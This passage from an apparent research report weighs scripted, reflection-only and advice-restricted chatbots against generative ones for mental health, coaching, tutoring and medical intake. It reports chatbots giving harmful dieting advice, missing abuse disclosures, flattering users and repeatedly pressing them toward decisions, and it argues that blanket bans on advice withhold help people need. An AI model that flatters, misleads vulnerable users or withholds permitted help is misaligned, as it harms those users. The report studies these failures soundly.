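Several reviews have pooled trials that measured symptoms. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) combined 15 studies, nine of rule-based chatbots and six of chatbots that run on language models. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combined ten trials with 1,301 participants. Eight trials used *retrieval-based* chatbots, which pick their replies from a prewritten stock, and two used generative ones.

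Both reviews express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In the table, positive numbers mean that chatbot users improved more than the comparison group, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Review and outcome | Prewritten replies | Generated replies |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, depression | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51), 8 studies | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55), 3 studies |
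| Du and colleagues, anxiety | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37), 8 studies | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76), 5 studies |
| Yuan and colleagues, depression | 0.25 (0.13 to 0.38), 8 studies | 0.27 (0.05 to 0.49), 2 studies |

In the first row, only the scripted chatbots have a statistically significant effect, but this doesn't show that they work better. The estimate for generative chatbots is higher, though much less certain. It rests on three studies, and its interval runs from serious harm to a very large benefit. When Du and colleagues compared the designs directly, generative chatbots did better by 0.10 for depression and 0.53 for anxiety, but neither difference was significant. Yuan and colleagues found almost no difference between the designs for depression, and no significant effect of chatbots overall on anxiety.

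In a third review, the ranking of the designs depends on the outcome measured. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) covers 31 trials among adolescents and young adults. For mental distress overall, generative chatbots had the largest effect, followed by retrieval-based and then rule-based ones. For depression alone, retrieval-based chatbots had the strongest reliable effect, and the result for generative chatbots was too uncertain to be significant. Only three of the 31 trials tested a generative chatbot, so a single unusual trial could change the order.

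If the benefits are about equal, an operator could choose a script for safety without giving up much symptom relief. But users notice the loss of flexibility. Of the 14 trials in Feng and colleagues' review that recorded open-ended feedback, ten had complaints about repetitive or rigid conversations, and six had complaints that the chatbot could not handle unexpected answers. In more than half of all the trials, over 20% of the people assigned to a chatbot dropped out. Many of the generative chatbots in these reviews ran on models far weaker than today's, so the comparison may understate what a current model could do.

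These reviews provide little evidence about harm. In an invented example, a chatbot improves 99 users in 100 by 0.27 and makes the other one worse by 2, a severe deterioration. The average effect falls only from 0.27 to 0.25, a difference well within the margin of error of every estimate in the table. Du and colleagues also left out studies of people at risk of suicide, whom a bad reply may harm most.

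Even the benefits may come less from the chatbot's design than from having something structured to do. Common Sense Media's 2026 assessment *AI Mental Health Apps* cites a test in which people who used ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, improved more than people who used a purpose-built AI chatbot.

### A model that follows the script

Developers can also give a model the script and let it choose the words. *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation* (Sun, de Wit and colleagues, 2025) tested this with conversations meant to encourage physical activity. Fifteen people with degrees in health or clinical psychology wrote a dialogue tree of 1,876 lines on 26 topics. The lines drew on cognitive behavioural therapy and motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons to change.

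Each of 43 participants then tried four chatbots. The first sent the experts' lines exactly as written. The second was OpenAI's GPT-4o with a topic and an instruction to act as a psychotherapist, but no script. The third was GPT-4o after further training on the scripts. In the fourth, GPT-4o received the conversation so far and the next steps the tree allowed, and replied within those steps. If the user asked something outside the script, it could answer and then return to its place in the tree.

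| | Script only | Model only | Model trained on scripts | Model prompted with script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted questions asked | 99% | 13% | 70% | 96% |
| Empathy, from 1 to 5 | 2.53 | 2.99 | 2.94 | 3.07 |
| Fit with motivational interviewing, from 1 to 5 | 3.13 | 3.13 | 3.31 | 3.74 |
| Motivation to change, from 1 to 5 | 2.86 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.42 |

The prompted model performed best. It did better than the pure script on empathy, engagement, language, motivation and fit with motivational interviewing, and better than the unscripted model on relevance and fit with motivational interviewing. The model trained on the scripts was significantly better than the pure script only on empathy. How a developer applies a script to a model can therefore matter as much as having one.

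This resembles the modular therapy manual in the earlier trial with children, which gave therapists tested procedures and let them choose which to use. In both cases, experts control the content and the order of steps more tightly than the wording. A pure script fixes all three, which limits the chatbot much more than most of the script's purposes require.

Sun and colleagues then tried a looser version with 21 people over ten days. The model first chose between asking a question, giving advice and reflecting what the user had said. It paraphrased the experts' lines for questions and advice, but it could write reflections freely, because the researchers considered them less risky. This version needed only 704 of the 1,876 lines, and users rated it about as highly as the fully scripted model. With so few participants, the study could have missed a sizeable difference.

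Neither study measured harm. Participants, most of them under 35, rated chatbots that talked about doing more walking. A badly reworded line about step counts can do little damage. But a small change in the wording of advice about medication or suicide could matter a great deal, so an operator would need to check the model's paraphrases before relying on them.

### Tessa, before and after

Tessa was a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University, helped lead the team that built it, with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. The version they tested could send only prewritten replies. Fitzsimmons-Craft said the team chose this design because they thought AI was not ready for people with eating disorders, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice*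 (2023).

In 2022, Cass, the company that ran the Tessa chatbot for NEDA, upgraded its systems and added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, so Tessa could compose replies that no eating-disorder specialist had seen. In spring 2023, NEDA announced that it was closing its long-running telephone helpline and promoted Tessa as a resource. NEDA's chief executive later said that the two decisions were separate and that Tessa was never meant to offer the human connection of the helpline.

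Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried Tessa in May 2023. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders. It soon suggested she could lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent screenshots.

Much of this advice would look ordinary on a general dieting website, so a general filter for harmful content might well have let it through. It was dangerous for these users because a focus on weight loss can feed an eating disorder. A specialist writing for them would have known to leave it out, which is an advantage of scripts written by people who know their audience.

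NEDA said that Cass had never told it about the change, which it would not have approved. Michiel Rauws, the founder of Cass, said that NEDA's contract covered the upgrade. Whichever account is right, the upgrade removed the limit that, in its designers' view, had made the tested version safe, and users had no way to tell. An operator that relies on a script needs control over changes to it, including those a supplier makes, and should repeat its safety tests after every upgrade.

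The case is weaker evidence about scripts than it first appears. In October 2022, Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder organisation, reported that Tessa told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks such as chips with healthy ones such as fruit. Rauws said this reply came from the prewritten script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. If Rauws is right, a script also gave harmful advice, though somebody could delete the line once they knew about it. Nobody published how many conversations Tessa had before and after the upgrade, so nobody can tell whether harmful replies became more common.

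In late 2025, Character.AI, a service on which people talk to AI characters, ended open-ended chat for users under 18 and offered them more structured features, such as interactive stories. It was facing a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. CrisisTalk reports that the suit claims a Character.AI chatbot emotionally manipulated him and encouraged him to kill himself. There appears to be no public data on whether the change reduced harm. A useful study would have to follow the teenagers who left as well as those who stayed, because some may have lied about their age or moved to a service with fewer limits.

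### Disclosures that the scripts missed

In 2018, BBC technology reporter Geoff White tested Woebot and Wysa with messages that a child in danger might send. One message said that the user was 12 and being sexually abused. Neither app told the apparent victim to seek emergency help, according to a case study in *2.3.1 Safety*. Another message, about vomiting on purpose to lose weight, received the reply "Sounds like a lot going on!", the parenting site HerFamily reported. England's Children's Commissioner concluded that the apps were not fit for purpose for young people.

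A writer may well have meant that reply for someone with a busy week, but the software sent it to someone who needed a doctor. BBC Science Focus' *Rise of the therapy chatbots* describes a worse failure, in which Woebot inadvertently endorsed child sexual exploitation. This can happen when a classifier files a report of abuse under relationship problems and the chatbot replies with a warm line about relationships. Woebot's developers later fixed the problem, according to the magazine.

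After fixing one phrase, developers still have the harder task of deciding what the software should look for. In the 2023 Woebot trial, the danger classifier's training instructions covered users who expressed "clear intent to harm themselves or others" or referred to recent action. On a plain reading, this does not include a child whom someone else is hurting. The classifier flagged at least one message from about a quarter of the generative group and a sixth of the scripted group, but Campellone and colleagues do not report how many worrying messages it missed. Both versions used the same classifier, so adding a model did not help with such cases.

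A more sensitive classifier would miss fewer disclosures of danger but raise more false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 100,000 messages disclose a danger, and that a classifier catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It finds 90 disclosures, misses 10 and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 12 is real. The false alarms are tolerable if the chatbot responds by asking a question and offering a phone number, but much less so if it ends the conversation, because then about 1,000 people lose the help they came for.

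A chatbot may let users correct it because it sometimes raises false alarms, but users in real danger can then dismiss a correct alarm. When Common Sense Media tested Wysa between January and April 2026, testers posing as suicidal teenagers could choose "You misunderstood" from its crisis menu, and Wysa changed the subject without asking anything further. Clinicians don't accept a single denial like this, because a frightened teenager may take back what they said. In conversations about eating disorders, Wysa started its crisis procedure only after a tester named a laxative. It had already received reports of vomiting, extreme exercise and marks on the knuckles, which can be a sign of repeated self-induced vomiting.

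By then, Wysa's results could no longer show how scripts alone perform. The company says it uses a "hybrid model", according to Well Beings' *Can We Build AI Therapy Chatbots That Help Without Harming People?*. The crisis menu looks like a fixed procedure, but Wysa also told a supposed 13-year-old that it had had a one-night stand, a reply that a clinical writer probably would not have approved. The app may have combined the weaknesses of both designs, though Common Sense Media did not separate scripted replies from generated ones.

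In November 2025, Common Sense Media and a Stanford laboratory found that the general-purpose chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI also failed to properly recognise or respond to mental health conditions that affect young people (Axios, *Chatbots unsafe for teen mental health support*, 2025). A capable model can connect signs that a keyword list treats separately, such as weight loss, stomach pain and marked knuckles, but the models tested could not do so dependably. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may do better.

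The two safest products in the 2026 assessment, Sonar and Alongside, are both services for schools that involve human staff. At Sonar, human coaches send every message, and an AI only suggests wording and flags concerns. Alongside lets students talk to a chatbot but alerts school staff when a conversation looks dangerous. When testers simulated a crisis on either service, a person phoned the student's guardian within 15 minutes. Human backup protects users only if a person learns of the danger. Alongside's software labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", and a counsellor checking that label would have had no reason to call.

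## Does reflecting or hinting instead of advising protect the user?

Sun and colleagues let their exercise chatbot word its own reflections because they considered reflections less risky than advice. An assistant that only restates what people say, or only gives hints, cannot recommend anything dangerous. Experiments support this approach when the user is trying to learn a skill. The support is much weaker for personal decisions, and a reflection can also do harm if it repeats a false belief to the person who holds it.

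### Simple and complex reflections

Counsellors use *reflective listening*, a key technique in motivational interviewing, to help clients notice their own beliefs and contradictions. *Generation, Distillation and Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing-Style Reflections* (Brown, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a client who says, "I don't like making other people uncomfortable with my smoking." A *simple reflection* rephrases this as "You don't enjoy making people feel uncomfortable with your smoking." A *complex reflection* adds a guess about what lies behind it, such as "You might be feeling self-conscious about your smoking." If the guess is wrong, the client can correct it, perhaps by saying that the real worry is a daughter with asthma.

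Counsellors have reasons for withholding advice that have little to do with its dangers. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) cites research in which the firmness of clients' commitments during motivational interviewing predicted whether they later acted on them. It also draws on self-determination theory, a theory of motivation in which people hold a choice less firmly if someone pushed them into it. In a crisis, acute stress also leaves people less able to absorb new information, so good support starts with listening and calming, as *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, 2026) explains.

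These reasons apply best to people who already have the facts they need or can safely wait for them. Most smokers know that smoking is harmful, and a counsellor can help them find their own reasons to stop. Listening helps much less when someone lacks the facts, like the user with a tight chest and new pills.

Models can produce single reflections reliably. Brown and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to reflect people's answers to questions about smoking, and human reviewers judged all 122 sampled replies consistent with motivational interviewing. GPT-2 XL, a far smaller model that the researchers trained on GPT-4's reflections, passed 92% of the time. An operator could therefore build a small model that does little except reflect.

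Even such a model would keep some influence over the user. A complex reflection describes a feeling in words the person did not use, and the person may adopt those words. Nepal and colleagues cite a study of a journaling tool in which users replaced their own emotional framing with that of the model's sentences. A reflection can also be wrong, as were many of those given by the scripted chatbot Woebot.

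### Helping someone think about a break-up

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) describes a related limit. If a user asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should help them think the question through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons, rather than give an answer. OpenAI said this new behaviour for high-stakes personal decisions would arrive soon.

This leaves ChatGPT much more latitude than reflection alone would, because it can still supply facts and arguments and withholds only the verdict. Holding back a verdict is sensible for an ordinary break-up, since the model has only one side of the story and the user has to live with the result. It is much less sensible if the user's boyfriend has started choking her during arguments. She needs to be told that she is in danger and where she can get help, and a balanced list of pros and cons could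 make leaving look like a matter of preference. OpenAI named no exceptions in its announcement and gave no measurements of how the change affected users.

### A career coach that kept asking

A trial of a career-reflection programme shows what can go wrong even when an assistant gives little advice. Serena Soh and colleagues randomly assigned young adults to answer open-ended questions in a plain online form or to discuss nearly the same questions with a GPT-4o agent. Over four days, participants chose a career goal, picked an obstacle and a strategy for it, planned three steps and imagined their future selves. They ran the trial with 165 students and then with a national sample of Americans, 224 of whom finished. In the national sample, both groups wrote about 1,400 words each.

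The form had no latitude, and it did slightly better than the agent on most of the outcomes that differed. In the national sample, people who used the agent scored 0.08 lower than those who used the form on exploring their options in depth, 0.07 lower on committing to a career, 0.08 lower on the feeling that life has purpose and meaning, and 0.04 higher on career doubt, all on standardised scales. But they scored 0.06 higher on career flexibility and, a month later, 0.13 higher on the breadth of careers they were exploring. These differences are small, and it isn't obvious that a 25-year-old should want less flexibility. But the form costs almost nothing to run, so an agent is worth building only if it does better than the form.

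Nepal and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the trial, then examined all 17,930 turns of the conversations, from 185 participants. Two people labelled a sample of 200 turns for behaviours such as praise, advice and challenge. The researchers tested several language models against these labels and used the ones that matched best to label every turn. The trial team had rewritten the system prompt between the two studies, so the audit covers one model under two sets of instructions.

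| Behaviour | Instruction to students' agent | Result | Instruction to national sample's agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Avoid long replies | 3.8 sentences on average | One or two sentences | 2.3 on average, and 72% within the cap |
| Praise | Don't overdo it | In 84% of turns | Don't validate automatically | In 52% of turns |
| Challenge | None | In 1.1% of turns | Ask gently challenging questions | In 1.2% of turns |
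| Advice | Offer suggestions | In 20% of turns | None | In 8% of turns |
| Several questions at once | Ask one at a time | In 39% of turns | None | In 42% of turns |
| Minimum session | At least 15 replies from the user | Reached in 7% of sessions | None | |

The agent largely kept only rules that a reader could check by counting or matching text, although it broke some countable rules too. It did poorly on rules about manner. Praise fell under the firmer wording, but the participants also differed between the studies, so the wording may not be the cause. The request for gentle challenges had no visible effect, and 55% of the national sample finished the programme without receiving one. The human coders agreed less about challenges than about any other behaviour, so the exact rate is uncertain, but challenges were clearly rare.

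An operator who read only the system prompt would have believed that this agent did not flatter people and sometimes questioned their plans. Nepal and colleagues recommend replacing such instructions with rules that someone can check in a transcript, such as "at most one praising phrase per reply". They promise that somebody will notice if a model breaks the new rule, but not that the model will follow it better.

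The agent followed its instructions to get a decision at each step, asking for about ten decisions per person in the national sample. In one exchange, which the researchers paraphrase, it asked whether seeking advice or applying for many jobs would work better. The participant said a combination would. The agent praised this answer and asked which one the participant would realistically try first. The participant guessed seeking advice, "maybe next week".

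Participants answered 1,145 of these demands. When an answer was not a decision, as happened 175 times, the agent almost always asked again. Just over half of the repeated demands produced a commitment, but people worded these commitments less firmly than their other ones, by about half a point on a five-point scale. Nearly half of all the demands also contained praise, often for one of the options. A form lets people write "I'm not sure" and move on, but one participant who used the agent wrote, "For this study I had to choose one direction."

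People who received more demands ended the programme with more doubt about their careers. One standard deviation more demands was associated with 0.25 standard deviations more doubt, after the researchers adjusted for initial doubt, age and gender. They tested 32 links between the agent's or participants' behaviour and later outcomes. Chance alone would make one or two look significant, but only this link remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

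The demands may not have caused the doubt. The agent asked again whenever someone hesitated, so hesitant people received more demands and might have ended up doubtful with any coach. Adjusting for doubt at the start only partly solves this, because some people become unsure as they think about their plans. The estimate also fell to 0.13 when the researchers left out the planning day and was not significant among the students, and the demands did not predict anything a month later. The demands also cannot explain why the agent's users were less committed than the people who filled in the form, since users who received more demands reported slightly more commitment, if anything. A better test would randomly assign people to an agent that asks for each decision once or to one that asks again.

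Both groups made their plans with little or no advice, so the trial did not test whether an advising agent would have done better. But its transcripts show that an assistant can press people toward a choice without recommending one. Nepal and colleagues suggest that reflection agents should ask for a decision once, accept "I'm not sure" as an answer, and never praise an option in a reply that asks someone to choose.

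### Questions, advice or both

In *Thinking Assistants*, Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni (2023) compared asking questions with giving advice. They asked 80 people whether professional success or work-life balance would matter more to them over the next five years. Each person considered this for at least five minutes with a blank diary page or a chatbot that asked questions, gave advice or did both. Two raters, who did not know which version they were reading, counted the separate reasons and strategies that came up.

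People whose chatbot both gave advice and asked questions showed significantly more reasoning than each of the other groups. The questions-only group did not do significantly better than the blank-page group. Some people in the questions-only group found the questions hard to answer and said they "weren't really going anywhere". In the advice-only group, eight of 20 people complained that the messages were too long or overloaded. The combined chatbot gave short pieces of guidance and asked questions that built on them. For example, it pointed out that knowing what you are willing to give up in the short term can clarify your priorities, then asked which parts of life were non-negotiable.

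The experiment is only suggestive, because it had about 20 people per group and one short session. Having more reasons does not make a decision better, and participants' own ratings of how deeply they had thought did not differ between groups. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt a limit that allows only questions, because a question may help more when it comes with some knowledge of the subject.

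Users may also resist being questioned. Park and colleagues deployed a combined assistant for people considering graduate school, and most users treated it as a source of direct answers. Those who kept doing so were about half as engaged as those who joined in the back-and-forth. They may have only wanted a fact, in which case being asked a question was a small nuisance that slowed them down.

Without such a limit, models tend to make the opposite mistake. Fonseca and colleagues had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Medium and DeepSeek-V3.2 talk to simulated people who had just learned that a relative had dementia. All four models wrote too much, talked more than they listened and began solving problems before they had explored the situation. Language models played the relatives and judged the conversations, so the study cannot show how a real caregiver would have felt, and stronger models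 have appeared since. But the results suggest that, instead of banning advice, the operator could require the assistant to find out what is going on before it advises, as Park and colleagues also recommend. In an emergency, the assistant would need permission to advise immediately.

### What is the withheld advice worth?

If a chatbot's advice does people little good, an operator loses little by withholding it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a large, relevant trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. In the trial, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the model advised them under one of eight sets of instructions. A control group talked to the model about hobbies and interests.

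Two to three weeks later, about 75% of the people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, and more than 60% did so even when the stakes were high. Yet the advice did not measurably improve their well-being compared with a control group that chatted about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the control group on a combined measure of mood, distress and satisfaction. By the follow-up, the gap was 0.02, which was indistinguishable from zero. People who followed the advice did feel better than those who ignored it, but the same was true of suggestions about hobbies, so perhaps people who act on suggestions tend to feel better anyway.

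The trial doesn't show that reflection would have served these people equally well, because no group received it. The control group's hobby conversations also contained suggestions, which 60% of the group reported following, so the trial compared two kinds of advice more than it compared advice with none. Like average symptom scores, average well-being can hide a large effect on a few people, such as someone who got a lump examined in time.

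The dip right after the conversation may come from dwelling on a problem rather than from the advice. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment in which people talked to an AI for a month about either emotional issues or politics. Those who discussed emotional issues ended with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations. If the topic itself lowers people's mood, an assistant that reflects their problems back to them at length would not avoid the effect and could prolong it.

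In the UK trial, Luettgau and colleagues also trained a classifier, with help from clinicians and other professionals, to catch harmful advice before participants saw it, so that the software could replace it with a new reply. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. Instructing the model to follow safer practice did not lower this rate. A ban on all advice might have prevented those messages too, but it would also have denied advice to the other 99% of participants, whereas the filter left the rest of the advice in place. However, the trial used a general sample, and people in crisis would have tested the filter much harder.

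Some of the withheld advice would probably have been good by ordinary standards. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts compared advice from language models with top-voted Reddit replies and ranked the models higher overall and on effectiveness and warmth. They preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. If an assistant is banned from giving advice, people who turn to an internet forum instead may get worse advice.

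### Hints in mathematics lessons

In education, giving students a correct answer can harm them, because they may not learn to find the next one themselves. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024, published in *PNAS* in 2025), with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the students solved practice problems and took a closed-book exam on very similar problems.

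The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another could also use a chatbot that ran on GPT-4 and worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third used a version instructed to give step-by-step hints without revealing the answer. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated by adding the estimated effects to the textbook group's averages.

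| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Chatbot that could give answers | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 0.65 | 0.32 |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The hinting version raised practice scores by 127%, and exam scores were almost the same as with a textbook. Limiting the chatbot to hints therefore prevented the harm but did not help students learn more. Students who used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who used the hinting version overestimated how well they had done on the exam.

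Besides its limit, the hinting chatbot had the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, both supplied by teachers. The ordinary chatbot had neither and gave the right answer only about half the time, so its wrong answers could have misled students. Bastani and colleagues checked whether students did worse on an exam problem if the chatbot often made errors on the matching practice problem. Errors in reasoning had no significant effect, and errors in arithmetic had at most a weak one. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?", which supports the researchers' view that many relied on the chatbot to solve the problems for them.

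This makes it likely that withholding answers mattered, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the protection came from hints and how much from the teachers' material. Current models seldom get school mathematics wrong, so researchers could now compare two tutors that both have the right answer and differ only in whether they reveal it. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI mentoring for disadvantaged students, also credits a design that prohibited giving answers. That design included guidance on study strategies and rules for escalating problems, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the ban either.

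Access to answers does not always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, with or without an ordinary AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on tests taken without it, and the gain was still there a week later. They spent less of their time writing and more looking for information. However, FutureEd's *From the Field* discusses a June 2026 working paper that adds to the evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning, including on mathematical word problems.

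Part of the difference is probably due to the purpose of the exercise. Students solve practice problems only for the practice, so a chatbot that solves one for them removes the whole benefit. An explanation of an unfamiliar topic, however, is part of what the student came to learn. For practice problems, a hint is usually the right reply, and a rule against giving answers is a sound limit. The rule makes much less sense when a user asks how many tablets are safe to take, because that user needs the number and has no use for learning how to derive it.

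### When a reflection repeats a false belief

Suppose a man writes, "My flatmate is putting something in my food, so I've stopped eating at home. I'm going to confront him tonight." A simple reflection might be "Your flatmate is tampering with your food, and you've decided to confront him." This would pass a filter that looks for advice, but it states a possible delusion as fact and treats the confrontation as settled. A rule that permits only reflections would allow both this reply and a better one, "You're frightened that someone is tampering with your food," which acknowledges the fear without confirming its cause.

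Sycophancy makes the worse wording more likely. Nepal and colleagues cite evidence that sycophancy comes partly from training on human preferences, since people often prefer replies that agree with them. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports that Myra Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots tended to go along with users who described harmful or even illegal behaviour. In related experiments, people who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. The man with the flatmate might leave such a conversation more convinced of the poisoning than before.

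In the announcement that included the break-up example, OpenAI acknowledged that an update earlier in 2025 had made ChatGPT too agreeable and said it had withdrawn the update. It also admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, though it called such cases rare. A model that misses these signs may keep reflecting the user's views when it should disagree.

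The career trial offers some reassurance about mild flattery, because participants who received the most praise did no worse than those who received the least. The agent praised people about half the time whether they were exploring options, describing a bad day or typing a few words, and more often after they committed to something. When they took a position on their careers, it affirmed them 42 times as often as it challenged them. This result does not extend to delusions. Everyone in the trial received some praise, and the researchers had no way to judge whether a stranger's career plan was a bad idea. The habit of praising plans is usually harmless when someone wants to apply to nursing school, but it could be disastrous with someone who plans to stop eating.

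Assistants that give advice are sycophantic too, and Cheng's research tested chatbots that were free to advise. Allowing advice therefore does not ensure that an assistant will correct anyone. But an assistant that can advise can at least say "I think you may be wrong about this", which is the reply a deluded or dangerous user most needs. A strict reflection rule forbids that reply along with bad advice, and it still allows sycophantic reflections.

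Operators can sometimes correct an assistant's tone with instructions. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot with 119 people before a larger study of relationship advice and noticed that the model escalated the emotional content of some conversations. They rewrote its instructions and confirmed in further internal tests that this had dealt with the problem. The career agent's designers had asked for gentle challenges and received almost none, but unlike Akbulut and colleagues, they found out only after the trial, when someone read the transcripts.

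When no wording seems to produce a behaviour, Nepal and colleagues suggest using a second model only to write one counterpoint per session, and counting how many counterpoints reach the user. That might suit a career programme, but the man with the flatmate needs something faster. The operator would have to let the assistant stop reflecting and say that it cannot confirm the poisoning, ask whether he or anyone else is in danger, and urge him to talk to someone he trusts before he confronts anybody.

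## Can an assistant take a medical history while withholding advice?

An assistant in a clinic can collect the facts from a patient and pass them to a physician, who advises the patient later. Google researchers built a system that works this way, and in a simulated trial it withheld advice about as well as human clinicians did, or better. They have weaker evidence that the physician's review improves the advice, and very little evidence about emergencies.

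### How guardrailed AMIE works

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (July 2025), Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues described a version of AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, that interviews patients by text but may not give them *individualized medical advice*. They defined this as a diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms, history or test results, or a recommendation tailored to the patient, such as a drug, a test, a referral or a change of diet. They chose this restriction because regulators generally reserve such advice for licensed professionals.

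The interview has three phases. In the first, the system asks about the main complaint, its history, other symptoms and the patient's background, and updates a summary before each reply. It moves on when it has enough information for a first list of possible diagnoses, or when it reaches a maximum number of turns. In the second, it revises this list at every turn and asks questions that could distinguish between the diagnoses. In the third, it reads its summary back to the patient, asks for corrections and questions, and explains that a physician will review the conversation.

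The limit therefore restricts what the system tells the patient but not how it reasons. It can ask about painkillers because it suspects a stomach ulcer, as long as it does not mention the ulcer.

The system prompt forbids individualized advice, but the researchers thought an instruction was not enough because worried patients often press for a diagnosis and a model trained to be helpful may offer one. A second agent therefore checks every reply before the patient sees it and, if it detects advice, rewrites the reply, making up to three attempts per turn. The researchers tested this checker on 100 older AMIE conversations labelled by medical students, and it classified about 96% of the replies correctly. With about 13 labelled replies per conversation, that rate means about one misjudged reply in every two interviews, although some of these errors would be harmless false alarms. The students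 initially agreed on only 80% of the labels.

After the interview, a third agent writes a note for the physician in a standard medical format. The note covers what the patient reported, any measurements, the likely diagnoses with reasons, and a plan. Constrained decoding keeps most of the note in that format. The agent also drafts a message telling the patient the diagnosis and next steps. A physician reads the note and draft message alongside the full transcript, edits whatever seems wrong, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient gets no diagnosis or plan until the physician decides.

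### Sixty simulated cases

Vedadi and colleagues tested the system on 60 invented cases. Actors played each patient three times by text chat: once with guardrailed AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The researchers recruited these clinicians in the United States, where nurse practitioners and physician assistants often treat patients under some degree of physician supervision. The clinicians worked under the same ban on advice as AMIE and wrote the same kind of note and message. More experienced physicians then reviewed the results without knowing who had done the interview, and a separate panel of physicians rated them.

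| | Guardrailed AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews free of individualized advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Interviews that definitely contained it | 0% | 15% | 5% |
| "Red flag" symptoms covered | 64% | 40% | 52% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Correct next steps included in the plan | 39% | 33% | 34% |
| Message accepted by the reviewing physician, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |

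The *red flags* were ten symptoms per case that could point to something serious. Guardrailed AMIE missed more than a third of them. Good clinicians would not ask about all ten either, as the researchers point out, and nobody had set a minimum for a safe interview. The plans were poor in every group and included well under half of the recommended steps. The diagnoses and plans in the table were scored by a Gemini model, which is, like AMIE, made by Google, but the human raters also preferred guardrailed AMIE's.

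The comparison with clinicians is less impressive than it looks. Physicians learn to form a diagnosis while they ask questions and to share it when they see fit. In this study they had to withhold it and work by text chat, and they had no training in doing either. Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates clinicians and warn against drawing conclusions about how they perform in ordinary practice. Some of the physicians' lapses were also sensible medicine. One told a pregnant patient with epilepsy to have a blood test because her drug dose might need adjusting.

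It is also unclear what counts as advice. One patient did not understand the words "complete mole" on her laboratory report. A nurse practitioner explained that this is an abnormal pregnancy that cannot produce a viable baby, that it can be associated with cancer, and that someone should be monitoring her hormone levels. Only one person rated each interview, and this rater did not count the explanation as definite advice, but another might have. A checker strict enough to block every doubtful reply would have blocked the explanation and left the patient not knowing what the frightening phrase meant.

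All three groups worked under the limit, so the study cannot show whether the limit prevented harm. Testing that would require a fourth group in which AMIE was free to advise. The reviewing physicians' edits offer limited evidence against the design. When the physicians edited guardrailed AMIE's notes, the diagnoses got worse in 22% of cases and better in only about 7%. Independent raters thought that 43% of the messages had not been edited properly. The physicians did consistently catch details that the system had made up, and they often added warnings about when to seek urgent care, which the ratings may not have captured well. They had no training in this kind of review, and an accurate diagnosis has more room to get worse than to get better. Still, an operator should not assume that a physician's signature makes the advice more accurate, even though it makes a licensed person responsible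 for it.

Reviewing a case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. They found the work tiring, though, partly because guardrailed AMIE wrote much longer notes than the clinicians did.

### Waiting for an answer

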